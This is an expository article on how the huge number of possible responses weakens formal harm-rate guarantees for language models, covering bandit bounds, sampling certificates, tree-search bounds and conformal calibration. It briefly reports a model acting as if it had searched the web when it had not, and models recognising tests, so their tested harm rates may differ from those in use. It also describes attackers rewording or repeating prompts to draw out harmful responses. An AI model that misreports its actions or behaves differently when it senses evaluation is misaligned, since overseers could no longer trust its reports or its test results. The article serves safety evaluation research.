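# How action-space size undermines formal guarantees for language model policies

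## How the number of possible outputs enters a guarantee

A formal guarantee for a machine-learning system is a theorem that uses assumptions about the system and its data to bound a quantity, such as how often the system errs or how much reward it earns. For the safety of a language model, the natural quantity to bound is the harm rate, the probability that the model's response is harmful. Much of the relevant theory comes from statistics and from the study of sequential decisions, where a system picks one option from a list, such as a medical treatment or a news headline. These guarantees usually weaken as the list grows, though the effect is small for a list of fifty headlines. A language model's list of possible responses is so long that many of the standard theorems, applied directly, show only that the harm rate is at most 1, which is true of any probability.

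Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a user's prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software samples one token and appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats until it reaches a stop token or a length limit. The new tokens form the response, and the product of their probabilities is the probability of the response. A language model therefore assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses. Decision theorists call any such rule a policy.

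With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^L possible responses of length L. If V = 100,000 and L = 500, which is about a page of English, the number of possible responses, K, is 10^2500. Including shorter responses would increase K by only about one part in 100,000. Almost all of these strings are gibberish, but excluding them does not reduce the count enough to help. Even if only two continuations made sense at each step, there would be 2^500 sensible responses, or about 3 × 10^150.

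### A whole response as one action

The simplest mathematical setting for such a system is the contextual bandit. In its usual form, set out in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026), a context arrives in each round, the learner picks an action according to its policy, and the environment returns a reward that depends on the context and the action. The learner sees only the reward of the action it took. The name comes from the one-armed bandit, or slot machine, which a gambler can learn about only by playing. For a language model, the context is the prompt and the action is the entire response. *From r to Q* (2024) contrasts this framing with one that treats each token as an action. If a harmless response earns 1 and a harmful one earns 0, the expected reward of a policy is 1 minus its harm rate.

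Theorists measure a learner by its regret. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, defines it for the case without contexts as

R(T) = μ*·T − [μ(a_1) + … + μ(a_T)],

where μ(a) is the average reward of action a, μ* is the average reward of the best action, and a_t is the action taken in round t. Regret is the total reward that the learner forgoes over T rounds because it did not know the best action from the start.

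Data are random, so a guarantee about learning or testing can fail by chance. A high-probability bound therefore states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data, the unknown quantity lies within ε of the estimate. The standard tool is Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent measurements between 0 and 1, the probability that their average differs from the true mean by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 185 measurements suffice. This calculation doesn't depend on K, the number of possible responses, provided that the policy was fixed before the measurements were collected. K matters when the data are also used to make a choice, or when they come from a policy other than the one being evaluated.

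A bound is vacuous if it is true but rules nothing out. An upper bound of 1 on the probability of harm is vacuous, and so is an upper bound of T on regret over T rounds when rewards lie between 0 and 1. A nonvacuous bound can still be weak, as a proof that a model harms at most 30% of its users would be.

### Learning by trial and error

When a learner searches for good responses to one prompt by trying them, the usual algorithms achieve regret of order √(KT log T), where K is the number of possible responses and T is the number of tries. Slivkins proves that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order √(KT) on every problem.

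The proof uses K actions, one of which is slightly better than the rest. The better action gives a reward of 1 with probability (1 + ε)/2, the others give it with probability 1/2, and the reward is otherwise 0. Telling the better action from one of the others with 99% reliability takes more than 1/(4ε²) trials. The learner doesn't know which action is better, and trying one gives no information about the others, so it needs on the order of K/ε² trials in total. Until then, it picks a wrong action with probability at least 1/12 in each round, losing ε/2 on average each time. Choosing ε proportional to √(K/T) makes the difference just too small to detect in T rounds, so the total loss is on the order of √(KT).

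Dividing the bound by T, the number of rounds, gives a loss per round of at most about √(K/T), where K is the number of possible outputs. With K = 10^2500 and T = 10^12, this is √(10^2488) = 10^1244. The bound is uninformative here because rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the loss per round can never exceed 1.

Once K exceeds T, the root expression is too large to be a valid lower bound as well, so Slivkins caps the version for contextual bandits at T. But better analysis will not remove the underlying difficulty. If a single response earns 1 and all others earn 0, then 10^12 different trials find it with probability 10^-2488. Ignoring constants, a loss of 0.1 per round after 10^12 trials requires K to be at most 10^10, which with this vocabulary limits responses to two tokens.

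Most research on "large" action spaces deals with far fewer actions than a language model has possible outputs. Aouali's largest experiments use datasets with up to a million actions, the scale of a shop's catalogue. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), a thesis on similar problems, states that the guarantees of the standard efficient algorithms "become vacuous" when there are many actions.

The number of samples needed also depends on K in problems that look much easier. In *The Sample Complexity of Multiclass and Sparse Contextual Bandits*, Erez, Chen and colleagues (2026) study the case where the rewards of all actions in a given context add up to at most s. With s = 1, this covers questions that have exactly one correct answer. Earlier algorithms needed about K/ε² samples, times a logarithmic factor, to come within ε of the best policy in a given class. Erez and colleagues reduce this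 to s/ε² + K/ε, with the same kind of factor, and prove a matching lower bound. This is a large improvement for a catalogue, but in the running example K/ε is still 10^2501.

For language models in particular, *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves a worst-case trade-off for algorithms that start from a base policy, typically the model before the new training. Such an algorithm must either make at least K/8 reward queries or draw a number of samples that grows with the coverage coefficient, a measure of how much more probability the target policy puts on some response than the base policy does. The growth levels off if it reaches either of two terms that are exponential in the problem's other parameters. This suggests that the coverage coefficient might replace K in a guarantee. If the base policy already produces good responses fairly often,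 the learner can concentrate on the responses that policy tends to produce and ignore the rest of the 10^2500.

### Choosing among candidates: the union bound

Hoeffding's inequality covers one candidate that somebody fixed in advance. In practice people compare many candidates on the same data and keep the one that scores best, and the best score among many is partly luck. The union bound pays for the search. The probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities. With K candidates, the chance that any of the K estimates misses by more than ε is therefore at most 2K·exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives

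n = (ln K + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²).

K now appears inside a logarithm because each additional measurement shrinks the failure probability by a constant factor, and it takes only 5,756 factors of e to cancel 10^2500. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 288,000 samples, which is a sizeable dataset but smaller than some that companies collect.

The table shows how far apart the two kinds of dependence are as the response gets longer, for a vocabulary of 100,000.

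| Response length L | Number of responses K | Loss per round √(K/T), with T = 10^12 | Samples for a union bound over K candidates (ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^5 | 0.0003 | 760 |
| 2 | 10^10 | 0.1 | 1,340 |
| 10 | 10^50 | 10^19 | 5,940 |
| 500 | 10^2500 | 10^1244 | 288,000 |

Doubling the output length squares K, the number of possible outputs. A guarantee that depends on K polynomially, as √K or K, becomes useless after a few tokens, while one that depends on ln K requires about twice the data when the length doubles. Whether the size of the action space undermines a guarantee therefore depends on how the guarantee scales with K.

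The last column comes with two caveats. The first is that the 288,000 samples suffice only if each one scores all K responses. For example, a sample could be a randomly chosen user together with a written rule that determines whether any given response would harm that user. Slivkins calls this full feedback and gives the example of an investor who buys one stock but sees in the evening how all the others did. A human rater scores only the one response they read, so the √(KT) bound applies again when the feedback comes from human ratings.

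The figure also covers only a single prompt. A policy that always gives the same answer to the same prompt chooses one of K outputs for each prompt, so for N prompts there are K^N such policies, and the logarithm of that number is N·ln K. A guarantee for a thousand prompts therefore requires 288 million samples. If prompts can also be up to 500 tokens long, N is 10^2500, and the bound requires more than 10^2500 samples even after taking the logarithm. A union bound over policies is useful only when the class is far smaller than the class of all policies and there is some reason to think it contains a good one.

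Slivkins gives a regret bound of order √(K·T·ln M) for the Exp4 algorithm, where K is the number of actions, T is the number of rounds and M is the number of policies in the class. The bound grows only logarithmically in the square root with M, because one observed reward gives information about every policy that would have taken the same action. K is not inside the logarithm, because an observed reward gives no information about the other actions. Shrinking the policy class does not reduce the factor K. Reducing it requires assumptions about the rewards, such as a structured reward model in which the score of one response carries information about the scores of others.

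### Reusing data from another policy

Trying out a new policy on live users is risky, so developers would like to estimate its harm rate from records of an older one. Importance weighting does this by correcting for the difference between the two. If π is the new policy, π₀ the policy that produced the records, and the i-th record consists of a prompt x_i, a response a_i and a reward r_i, the estimate is

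(1/n) · Σ [π(a_i | x_i) / π₀(a_i | x_i)] · r_i.

The fraction is a density ratio, so a response that the new policy gives ten times as often as the old one counts ten times as much. The estimate is exactly right on average, as long as the old policy assigns nonzero probability to every response the new one might give.

The variance of this estimate can grow with K. Suppose the old policy chose uniformly among the K responses and the new one always gives one particular response. The weight is then K if the record contains that response and 0 if it doesn't. For rewards of 0 or 1 and a new policy with true value v, the variance of a single term is Kv − v². With v = 1/2 and 10^12 records, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.7 × 10^1244. In practice, the chance that even one record matches is 10^-2488, so the analyst will see an estimate of exactly zero. If r_i records harm instead of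 reward, any such policy, however dangerous, will have an estimated harm rate of zero.

The effect is already visible with short lists. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) simulates a recommender with 10,000 items and a new policy that spreads its choices evenly over the ten best. When the old policy logs items uniformly, only one record in a thousand involves one of those ten, and each such record carries a weight of 1,000. In small samples, the estimates cluster at the extremes of zero and one. When the old policy instead concentrates on the ten items that looked best according to noisy predictions, 1,000 records give estimates as accurate as those from 100,000 uniform ones.

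In practice, the records would come from another language model rather than from uniformly random strings of tokens, so the weight would be the density ratio between two models that may be quite similar. But the ratio for a whole response is a product over its tokens. If the new model makes each token of some response just 10% more likely than the old model did, the ratio after 500 tokens is 1.1^500, or about 5 × 10^20. That is far smaller than 10^2500 but still much too large to be a useful weight. Two policies have to be very close before we can use records of one to certify the other.

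K, or a number close to it, also appears when a proof caps the probability of each harmful response separately and then adds up the caps. If K is 10^2500 and only one response in 10^1000 is harmful, there are still 10^1500 harmful responses. To certify a harm rate of at most 1% this way, the proof would have to cap the probability of each one at 10^-1502.

### Why single tokens do not solve the problem

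One could reply that a model picks from only 100,000 tokens at a time, five hundred times in a row, and never from all 10^2500 outputs at once. The token-level Markov decision process formalizes this view as a series of choices in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) models generation this way, with a deterministic transition that appends the token to the text.

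In *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement*, Wen, Liao and colleagues (2024) argue that splitting each response into tokens reduces the growth of the action space from V^L to V × L, where V is the vocabulary size and L is the response length. Their model has a vocabulary of 32,016 and writes up to 256 tokens, so the reduction is from about 10^1153 to about 8 million. This is correct and useful as a claim about computation, because the algorithm can consider every possible next token at each step of a response. But V × L counts only the choices in a single response. A different first token changes the text that the second token follows, so the second choice is a different problem.

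Treating each token as a separate action reduces the number of actions but increases the number of states. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives the state space as V^C, where V is the vocabulary and C is the number of tokens the model can take in at once. In the running example, there are about 10^2495 unfinished texts in which the model may have to pick a next token. With 100,000 choices for each, there are again about 10^2500 combinations of state and action.

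A lower bound from Krishnamurthy and colleagues, restated in *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (2016), shows that the relocation doesn't help the learner. The bound uses a tree with V branches at every fork and L levels, where moves are deterministic and rewards come only at the tips. Every tip gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, except one, which does so with probability 1/2 + ε. This corresponds to text generation with a reward at the end, and has the same structure as the hidden-coin problem in the bandit proof. In the worst case, any algorithm that observes fewer than about V^L/ε² complete paths has at least a one-in-three chance of failing to find a policy within ε of the best, even if it is given a list of V^L candidate value functions that includes the correct one. The logarithm of the list's length is only 5,756 in the running example, but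 this doesn't reduce the number of paths needed, because the learner observes only one path at a time.

*Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning* (Majeed and Hutter, 2020) offers a more hopeful result by splitting each action into a series of yes-or-no decisions. Done naively, this multiplies the number of states by the number of actions minus one, which again moves the difficulty instead of removing it. But the paper shows that if histories that lead to similar rewards are grouped together, the number of grouped states has an upper bound that grows only logarithmically with the number of actions. This bound applies to the number of states in a good grouping, not to the number of samples needed to find one. Anyone who knew which half-finished texts to group together would already know a good deal about which responses are harmful.

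Training language models on rewards works with far fewer than 10^2500 trials because real rewards are not hidden in a single leaf and training starts from a model that already writes sensible text. A theorem that does not use such facts about the particular reward and model must also cover the case where only one leaf is rewarded. To avoid depending on K, a guarantee must assume some such fact, and that assumption then needs checking.

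### Five questions for any guarantee

1. Which quantity does the theorem bound? Regret is not harm. If every policy in the class harms 40% of users, a learner with zero regret does too.
2. What takes the place of K? It may be the logarithm of a number of policies, a density ratio, a dimension of the reward model or nothing at all. Whatever it is, someone has to be able to compute or bound it for an actual language model.
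3. What harm rate could one certify with realistic data? Thousands or perhaps millions of labelled responses are realistic, and 10^12 are not. A bound can shrink at an excellent rate and still stand above 1 at any sample size that anyone will reach.
4. Which policy does it cover? A regret bound concerns the average over a whole learning process. Other bounds hold for a randomised mixture of models, or for a model with a filter around it, and the system that people actually use may be neither.
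5. On which prompts does it hold? An average over a fixed distribution of prompts permits a harm rate of 100% on rare ones, and a user with bad intentions will go looking for those.

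## Estimating the harm rate of a finished model by sampling

The number of possible responses doesn't matter when testing a model that will not change further. A tester sends the model a prompt, samples a response and has a rater or a program label it harmful or harmless. Each label is like a flip of a biased coin that lands on "harmful" with probability equal to the harm rate. The label has only two possible values, whether the model has ten possible responses or 10^2500.

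Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound that doesn't depend on K, but it requires far more samples than necessary when harm is rare. To certify a harm rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, it needs about 1.5 million samples, all harmless, while an exact binomial calculation using the same kind of labels needs about 3,000.

### The Clopper-Pearson interval

If the harm rate is q, the number of harmful labels among n independent samples follows the binomial distribution, so exactly k of them occur with probability C(n,k)·q^k·(1 − q)^(n−k). In 1934 Clopper and Pearson built a confidence interval directly from this formula. Suppose that x of the n responses are harmful. The upper end of the interval, p_U, is the harm rate at which x or fewer harmful labels would have probability α/2. The lower end, p_L, is the rate at which x or more would have probability α/2:

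Σ_{k=0..x} C(n,k)·p_U^k·(1 − p_U)^(n−k) = α/2

Σ_{k=x..n} C(n,k)·p_L^k·(1 − p_L)^(n−k) = α/2

The interval contains the true harm rate with probability at least 1 − α, for any sample size and any harm rate. A tester who wants only an upper bound can assign all of α to the first equation.

When every sample is clean, the sum in that equation has a single term, (1 − p_U)^n. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives p_U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p, the bound is close to 3/n. The two-sided interval uses 0.025 instead of 0.05, which raises the bound to about 3.7/n. *Scoring What Matters* (2026), a paper on comparing language models, points out that two more familiar methods, the bootstrap and Student's interval, give [0, 0] when no event occurs, so a tester who relied on them could report a harm rate of exactly zero after ten clean responses.

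By the 3/n rule, 3,000 sampled responses with no harmful ones give an upper bound of 0.1% on the harm rate, and three million give a bound of one in a million. A single harmful response among 3,000 raises the bound from 0.1% to 0.16%. At a minute per response, a human rater needs 50 hours to label 3,000 responses and about 25 years of full-time work to label three million. Even a rate of one in a million may be too high for a model that receives a billion prompts a day, since it would allow a thousand harmful responses daily.

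The tester has to fix the sample size n in advance. Someone who keeps sampling until the confidence interval looks good needs a confidence sequence instead, which gives wider intervals. Likewise, a developer who tests many models on the same samples and keeps the best must correct for that selection, for example with a union bound or a PAC-Bayes bound.

### A lower bound from part of the response tree

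If a test finds no harmful responses, the lower end of the interval for the harm rate q stays at zero. Raising it requires at least one harmful response, which takes about 1/q samples on average to find, or ten million if q is 10^-7. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) found a way to prove a positive lower bound without drawing that many samples.

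The possible responses to a prompt form a tree in which each branch adds a token and each leaf is a complete response. With a vocabulary of V tokens and a response length of L tokens, the tree has V^L leaves, or 10^640 for V = 100,000 and the 128-token limit in the paper's experiments. Adding up the probabilities of all the harmful leaves would give the exact harm rate, but there are too many leaves to check.

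A partial sum is still a valid lower bound because the leaves are mutually exclusive outcomes, so leaving out harmful ones can only make the total smaller. The probabilities come directly from the model, so the bound holds with certainty, not just with 95% confidence. Nazeri and colleagues also assume that once a response becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows. They can therefore count the full probability of reaching a harmful beginning without expanding the branches beyond it. Their search favours branches that look likely to lead to harm, and a poor guess makes the bound looser but still valid.

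The experiments tested Phi-4, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on requests for dangerous or criminal advice. Both methods were limited to 1,000 generated tokens. The table gives the results with sampling restricted to the 20 most likely tokens at each step and a temperature of 1.0, which does not sharpen the model's token probabilities.

| Model | Subject of the request | Sampling: 95% interval for the harm rate | Tree: exact lower bound |
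|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Explosives, for peaceful purposes | 0 to 0.284 | 3.1 × 10^-14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Explosives | 0 to 0.052 | 4.1 × 10^-7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Wi-Fi hacking | 0 to 0.092 | 4.3 × 10^-8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Bank robbery | 0 to 0.119 | 1.8 × 10^-8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Explosives | 0 to 0.068 | 2.2 × 10^-7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Bank robbery | 0.0006 to 0.131 | 8.2 × 10^-9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Wi-Fi hacking | 0.027 to 0.235 | 5.7 × 10^-16 |

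In the first five rows, sampling found no harmful responses, but the tree search proved that some exist. The search also returns these responses, which developers can use for further training. But the proved rates are tiny. If users sent the Phi-4 prompt a billion times a day, a harm rate of exactly 3.1 × 10^-14 would produce one harmful response in about 90 years.

Sampling does better in the last two rows. For the Wi-Fi request to Llama 3.1 8B, 10% of the sampled responses were harmful, which gave a Clopper-Pearson lower bound of 2.7% on the harm rate. The tree bound was lower by a factor of nearly 5 × 10^13, likely because the harmful probability was spread over many wordings and the search reached only a few of them. The tree method is therefore worth using mainly when harm is too rare to find by sampling.

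The sampling intervals are wide mostly because 1,000 tokens are not enough for many responses. An upper end of 0.284 corresponds to 11 responses, all harmless. A larger token budget would lower the upper end at the usual rate of 3.7/n, where n is the number of harmless responses, but the tree search does not lower it.

### Why an exact upper bound is so much harder

The total probability of the harmful leaves found so far is a lower bound on the probability of harm. An upper bound that holds with certainty must add all the probability not yet examined, since any unexplored branch might be harmful.

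Suppose a model writes 32 tokens, each chosen from two equally likely options, so it has about 4.3 billion equally likely responses. Even if all of them are harmless, an exact proof that the harm rate is at most 0.1% has to check 99.9% of them, directly or indirectly. Random sampling can establish the same bound from 3,000 harmless responses because it accepts a 5% chance of being wrong. That sample size doesn't depend on the number of possible responses, but requiring certainty makes the work grow with the action space again.

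In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) compute exact upper and lower bounds. Their program explores the most likely unfinished response first and counts all unresolved probability against the model. They prove that no other order of exploration resolves every response above a given probability in fewer runs of the model. On a privacy task with responses of at most 16 tokens, the average gap between the two bounds was at most 0.043 for each of five models.

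Longer responses were harder. When Qwen3-4B was prompted to continue toxic text with at most 32 tokens, the average gap fell from 0.268 after 82 model runs per prompt to 0.178 after about 4,070, so fifty times the computation reduced the uncertainty by a third. Wadhwa and colleagues count a prompt as safe if the harm rate is at most 10%. Sampling can certify this with 29 responses of any length if all of them are harmless.

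Refusals are especially hard to certify as safe because they can be worded in many ways, each too improbable for the program to resolve. In a test of a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, 301 of the sampled chains of thought ended in a decision to refuse, but the program could certify only one of the resulting answers as safe.

### Estimating rare outputs without a proof

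Some methods fall between counting samples and exploring trees. They estimate very small probabilities but give no guarantee about any single estimate. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares several of them on small transformers. Some search for inputs that produce the rare output, and others extrapolate from the model's internal activations. The search methods were generally more accurate.

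In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead fix the prompt and sample from a version of the model that they deliberately made less safe. They correct for the difference between the two models by importance weighting, treating the less safe model as the older policy. The method matched estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate harm rates around 10^-4.

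As with old records, an estimate can be far too low if the unsafe model seldom gives the harmful responses that the real one would, and nothing in the output shows when this has happened. Angell and colleagues checked their method against 10,000 ordinary samples per prompt and left out the prompts where those samples contained no harm. Their comparison therefore provides little evidence about accuracy for harm rates far below 10^-4, although the paper lists some estimates as small as 5 × 10^-12.

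Another approach estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. If one response in ten passes a first severity threshold, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on, the chance of passing six thresholds is one in a million. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use this method to estimate how often prompts cause extremely long or repetitive output, with as few as 200 evaluations. Their prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they warn against treating the results as rates in actual use.

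These methods can underestimate or overestimate the harm rate. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), searches over inputs often find no trigger for the rarest outputs and return zero, while a method based on activations tends to overestimate. The methods are useful for finding problems and comparing models, but an estimate of 10^-9 from one of them does not certify that the true rate is that low. The 3/n rule remains the least resource-intensive way to certify a bound.

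### Errors in the harm classifier

All of this takes the labels as correct. Three million labels will in practice come from a program, usually another language model, and its errors can easily outnumber the harmful responses. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, write the relation as

flagged rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × harm rate,

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of harmful responses that the classifier flags, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. Their method estimates both from a small set of human labels and adjusts the pass mark of the test for the uncertainty.

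This works for common failures but not for rare harms. In their main synthetic example, Feng and colleagues test for a failure rate of 25%, using 100 human labels and 10,000 from the classifier. Suppose instead that the harm rate is 0.1%, and that the classifier has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. It will flag 1.089% of the model's responses, compared with 1% for a perfectly safe model. Estimating the FPR with a standard error of half that difference takes about 50,000 human-labelled harmless responses. If humans found no harm in 50,000 of a model's responses, the developers could certify a harm rate of at most 0.006% without the classifier. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that their normal approximation may lose precision when failures are rare, and suggest using Clopper-Pearson bounds instead.

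It takes less work if people check only the responses that the classifier flags. False alarms then take up reviewers' time but do not distort the result, and if the reviewers confirm no harm in n samples, the bound is 3/(n × TPR). The TPR also needs a bound. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) gets one for a related problem by applying Clopper-Pearson to the number of attacks that a guardrail model misses among labelled malicious examples. If a classifier catches all of 300 harmful responses, its TPR is at least 99% with 95% confidence. But those 300 have to be a random sample of the harmful responses that the tested model would give, which are hard to collect if only one response in a million is harmful.

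Sometimes the definition of harm is crude. In one of the bank robbery experiments, Nazeri and colleagues counted a response as harmful if it contained any word from a list that included "fire" and "tunnel". The bound is exact for this definition, even if the definition captures harm poorly.

### From one prompt to many

Three thousand harmless responses to one prompt certify a low harm rate on that prompt. If the tester draws a new prompt from some population for each response, the same calculation bounds the average harm rate over that population. Repeated sampling from a fixed set of 32 prompts gives neither guarantee, so *Scoring What Matters* treats the three cases as separate quantities.

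A model with an average harm rate of 0.1% could still respond harmfully every time to one prompt in a thousand, and small changes in wording can be enough to find such a prompt. Angell and colleagues used a language model to reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to defeat the safety training. Rewording one request about spreading xenophobia raised Phi-4's estimated harm rate from about 10^-6 to 0.19. Certifying each of the 7,725 rewordings separately at 0.1% would take about 23 million samples with no harmful output, before correcting for the number of tests.

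Real traffic is probably the best available population to sample for ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations from earlier versions of ChatGPT and had OpenAI's next model write the next reply. Their study covers about 1.3 million conversations. They set the threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, which corresponds to 100,000 clean conversations by the 3/n rule. They note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

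The forecasts were usually within a small factor of the rates after release, but one was far too low. The simulation predicted that the model would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and the real environment. A confidence interval covers only sampling error, so more samples would not have fixed this.

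A clean random sample provides very little evidence about the worst prompt an attacker can find, and attackers can also repeat a prompt. At a harm rate of 0.1%, 3,000 attempts produce at least one harmful response with 95% probability, so the attacker needs about as many attempts as the tester needed clean samples. When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful response to 74% of the requests, compared with 1.6% when it gave only its single most predictable answer. Conformal methods can put a calibrated lower limit on the number of attempts before the first unsafe response, but this guarantee again holds only on average over a population of prompts.

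### Changes after the test

The certificate applies only to one combination of weights, sampling settings and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the conversation). In the tree experiments, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.2 moved the lower bound for one prompt from 2 × 10^-7 to 3 × 10^-33. Further training can have a much larger effect. Deployed systems also change without a new release. Williams and colleagues found that the typical misbehaviour rate varied more over a single model's lifetime than between successive models, partly because OpenAI updated the system prompts during that time.

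A model can also behave differently because it recognises a test, so its harm rate during testing can differ from its rate in use even if nobody changes its weights. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for their simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones, which is a good reason to sample from real traffic. A more capable model might still be able to tell the simulated conversations from real ones.

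## Conformal calibration of answers and claims

A sampling test measures how often a system errs without changing it. If the rate is too high, a developer can filter the system's output more and more strictly until few errors get through. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s, uses labelled examples to set the filter's strictness and guarantees a limit on the remaining error rate. It works with any model, and the guarantee does not depend on K, the number of possible responses.

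### The procedure and its proof

The method needs a score s(x, y) that is high when answer y seems a poor fit for input x. For a language model, this could be the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the answer. A bad score makes the results less useful but does not invalidate the guarantee. The usual version has four steps:

1. Collect n calibration examples, each an input with its correct answer, that played no part in training the model or designing the score.
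2. Compute the score of the correct answer in each example.
3. Sort these n scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and α is the error rate the developer will tolerate.
4. For a new input, return the set of all answers that score q or less.

With 99 examples and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, and the set for a new input contains the correct answer with probability at least 90%.

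The proof assumes that the n calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not change when their order does. Independent draws from one population satisfy this. Suppose also that no two scores are equal. The score of the new correct answer is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1 among all n + 1 scores. It is at most q exactly when its rank is at most k, so

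P(correct answer is in the set) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Each example contributes one number to this argument, the score of its correct answer, and only the rank of the new example's number matters. The argument does not use wrong answers, so it holds whether there are four or 10^2500 of them.

The same equation shows that the containment rate, the probability that the set includes the correct answer, exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1). A developer who tolerates a 10% error rate will therefore get a rate close to 10%. If α is below 1/(n + 1), then k is n + 1. No calibration score has that rank, so the set must include every answer.

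The guarantee is marginal, meaning it averages over inputs and over possible calibration sets. Like a low average harm rate, it can coexist with constant failure on one kind of input. The containment rate also varies with the calibration examples the developer draws, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points for 99 examples. If users start asking different kinds of questions after calibration, the new examples are not exchangeable with the old ones, and the guarantee no longer holds.

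### Conformal risk control and its sample floor

Many errors are a matter of degree. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to any loss that has an upper limit B and never increases as the system becomes more cautious. Let λ be the level of caution and L_i(λ) the loss on example i. The procedure picks the smallest λ for which

[L_1(λ) + … + L_n(λ) + B] / (n + 1) ≤ α.

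The extra B stands in for the new example's loss, which is not yet known and could be as large as B.

The proof compares the chosen level with λ', the smallest level at which the average of all n + 1 true losses is at most α. The chosen level is at least as cautious as λ', because the rule gives the new example the largest possible loss. The new example's true loss is therefore no larger at the chosen level than at λ'. Since λ' does not depend on the order of the examples, the new one is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 even when λ' is known. Its expected loss at λ' is therefore their average loss, which is at most α.

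In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 medical images to calibrate a program that marks polyps, with a target of missing 10% of polyp pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the program missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

The extra B also sets a floor on the amount of data. Even if every calibration loss is zero, the rule requires B/(n + 1) ≤ α, which rearranges to

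n ≥ B/α − 1.

When harm counts as a loss of 1, a target risk α of one in a thousand requires at least 999 calibration examples, and one in a million requires at least 999,999. These figures assume that no harmful example gets past the filter during calibration. Each one that does adds another 1/α examples to the minimum. With too few examples, the procedure falls back on its most cautious setting, which typically produces a refusal or an empty answer.

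This minimum is about a third of what the Clopper-Pearson method needs for the same rate, because conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee. It bounds the harm rate only on average over calibration sets, while a Clopper-Pearson bound holds for at least 95% of them.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without the condition that loss never increases with caution, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target. A developer can restore the condition by replacing the loss at each λ with the highest loss at that λ or any more cautious one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with correcting only the average loss curve, a less conservative method that guarantees the target only in the limit of infinite data.

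### Sets of sampled answers

K drops out of the proof but remains in step 4 of the procedure, which calls for every answer that scores below the threshold. Nobody can score 10^2500 responses. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch et al., 2023) builds the set by sampling instead. The method draws one response at a time and discards it if its estimated quality is too low or if it is too similar to one already in the set. Sampling stops when a confidence score for the whole set is high enough, or after 20 draws.

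The developer chooses the three thresholds that control this process from a finite grid. For each combination, the program counts the calibration prompts whose set contains no acceptable response. It then computes how likely so few misses would be if the true miss rate were above the target. After a correction for testing several combinations, the method guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data that the containment rate is at least 1 − ε. This is stronger than the basic conformal guarantee because it holds for most individual calibration sets, although it still averages over prompts.

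Quach and colleagues tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, with δ = 0.05. The average miss rate never exceeded the target. On trivia, a stopping rule based on the model's probabilities produced sets less than half the size of those from a rule that only counted draws.

Each task needs a labeller to decide which responses are acceptable. For the X-ray reports, a program extracted 14 findings from the generated report and from a radiologist's report, and all 14 had to match. The guarantee still holds if the labeller is too strict, because a set that passes a stricter test also passes the real one, but it no longer holds if the labeller accepts bad responses. The theorem also requires prompts to be drawn independently from a fixed distribution, so it does not cover conversations in which each prompt depends on the last.

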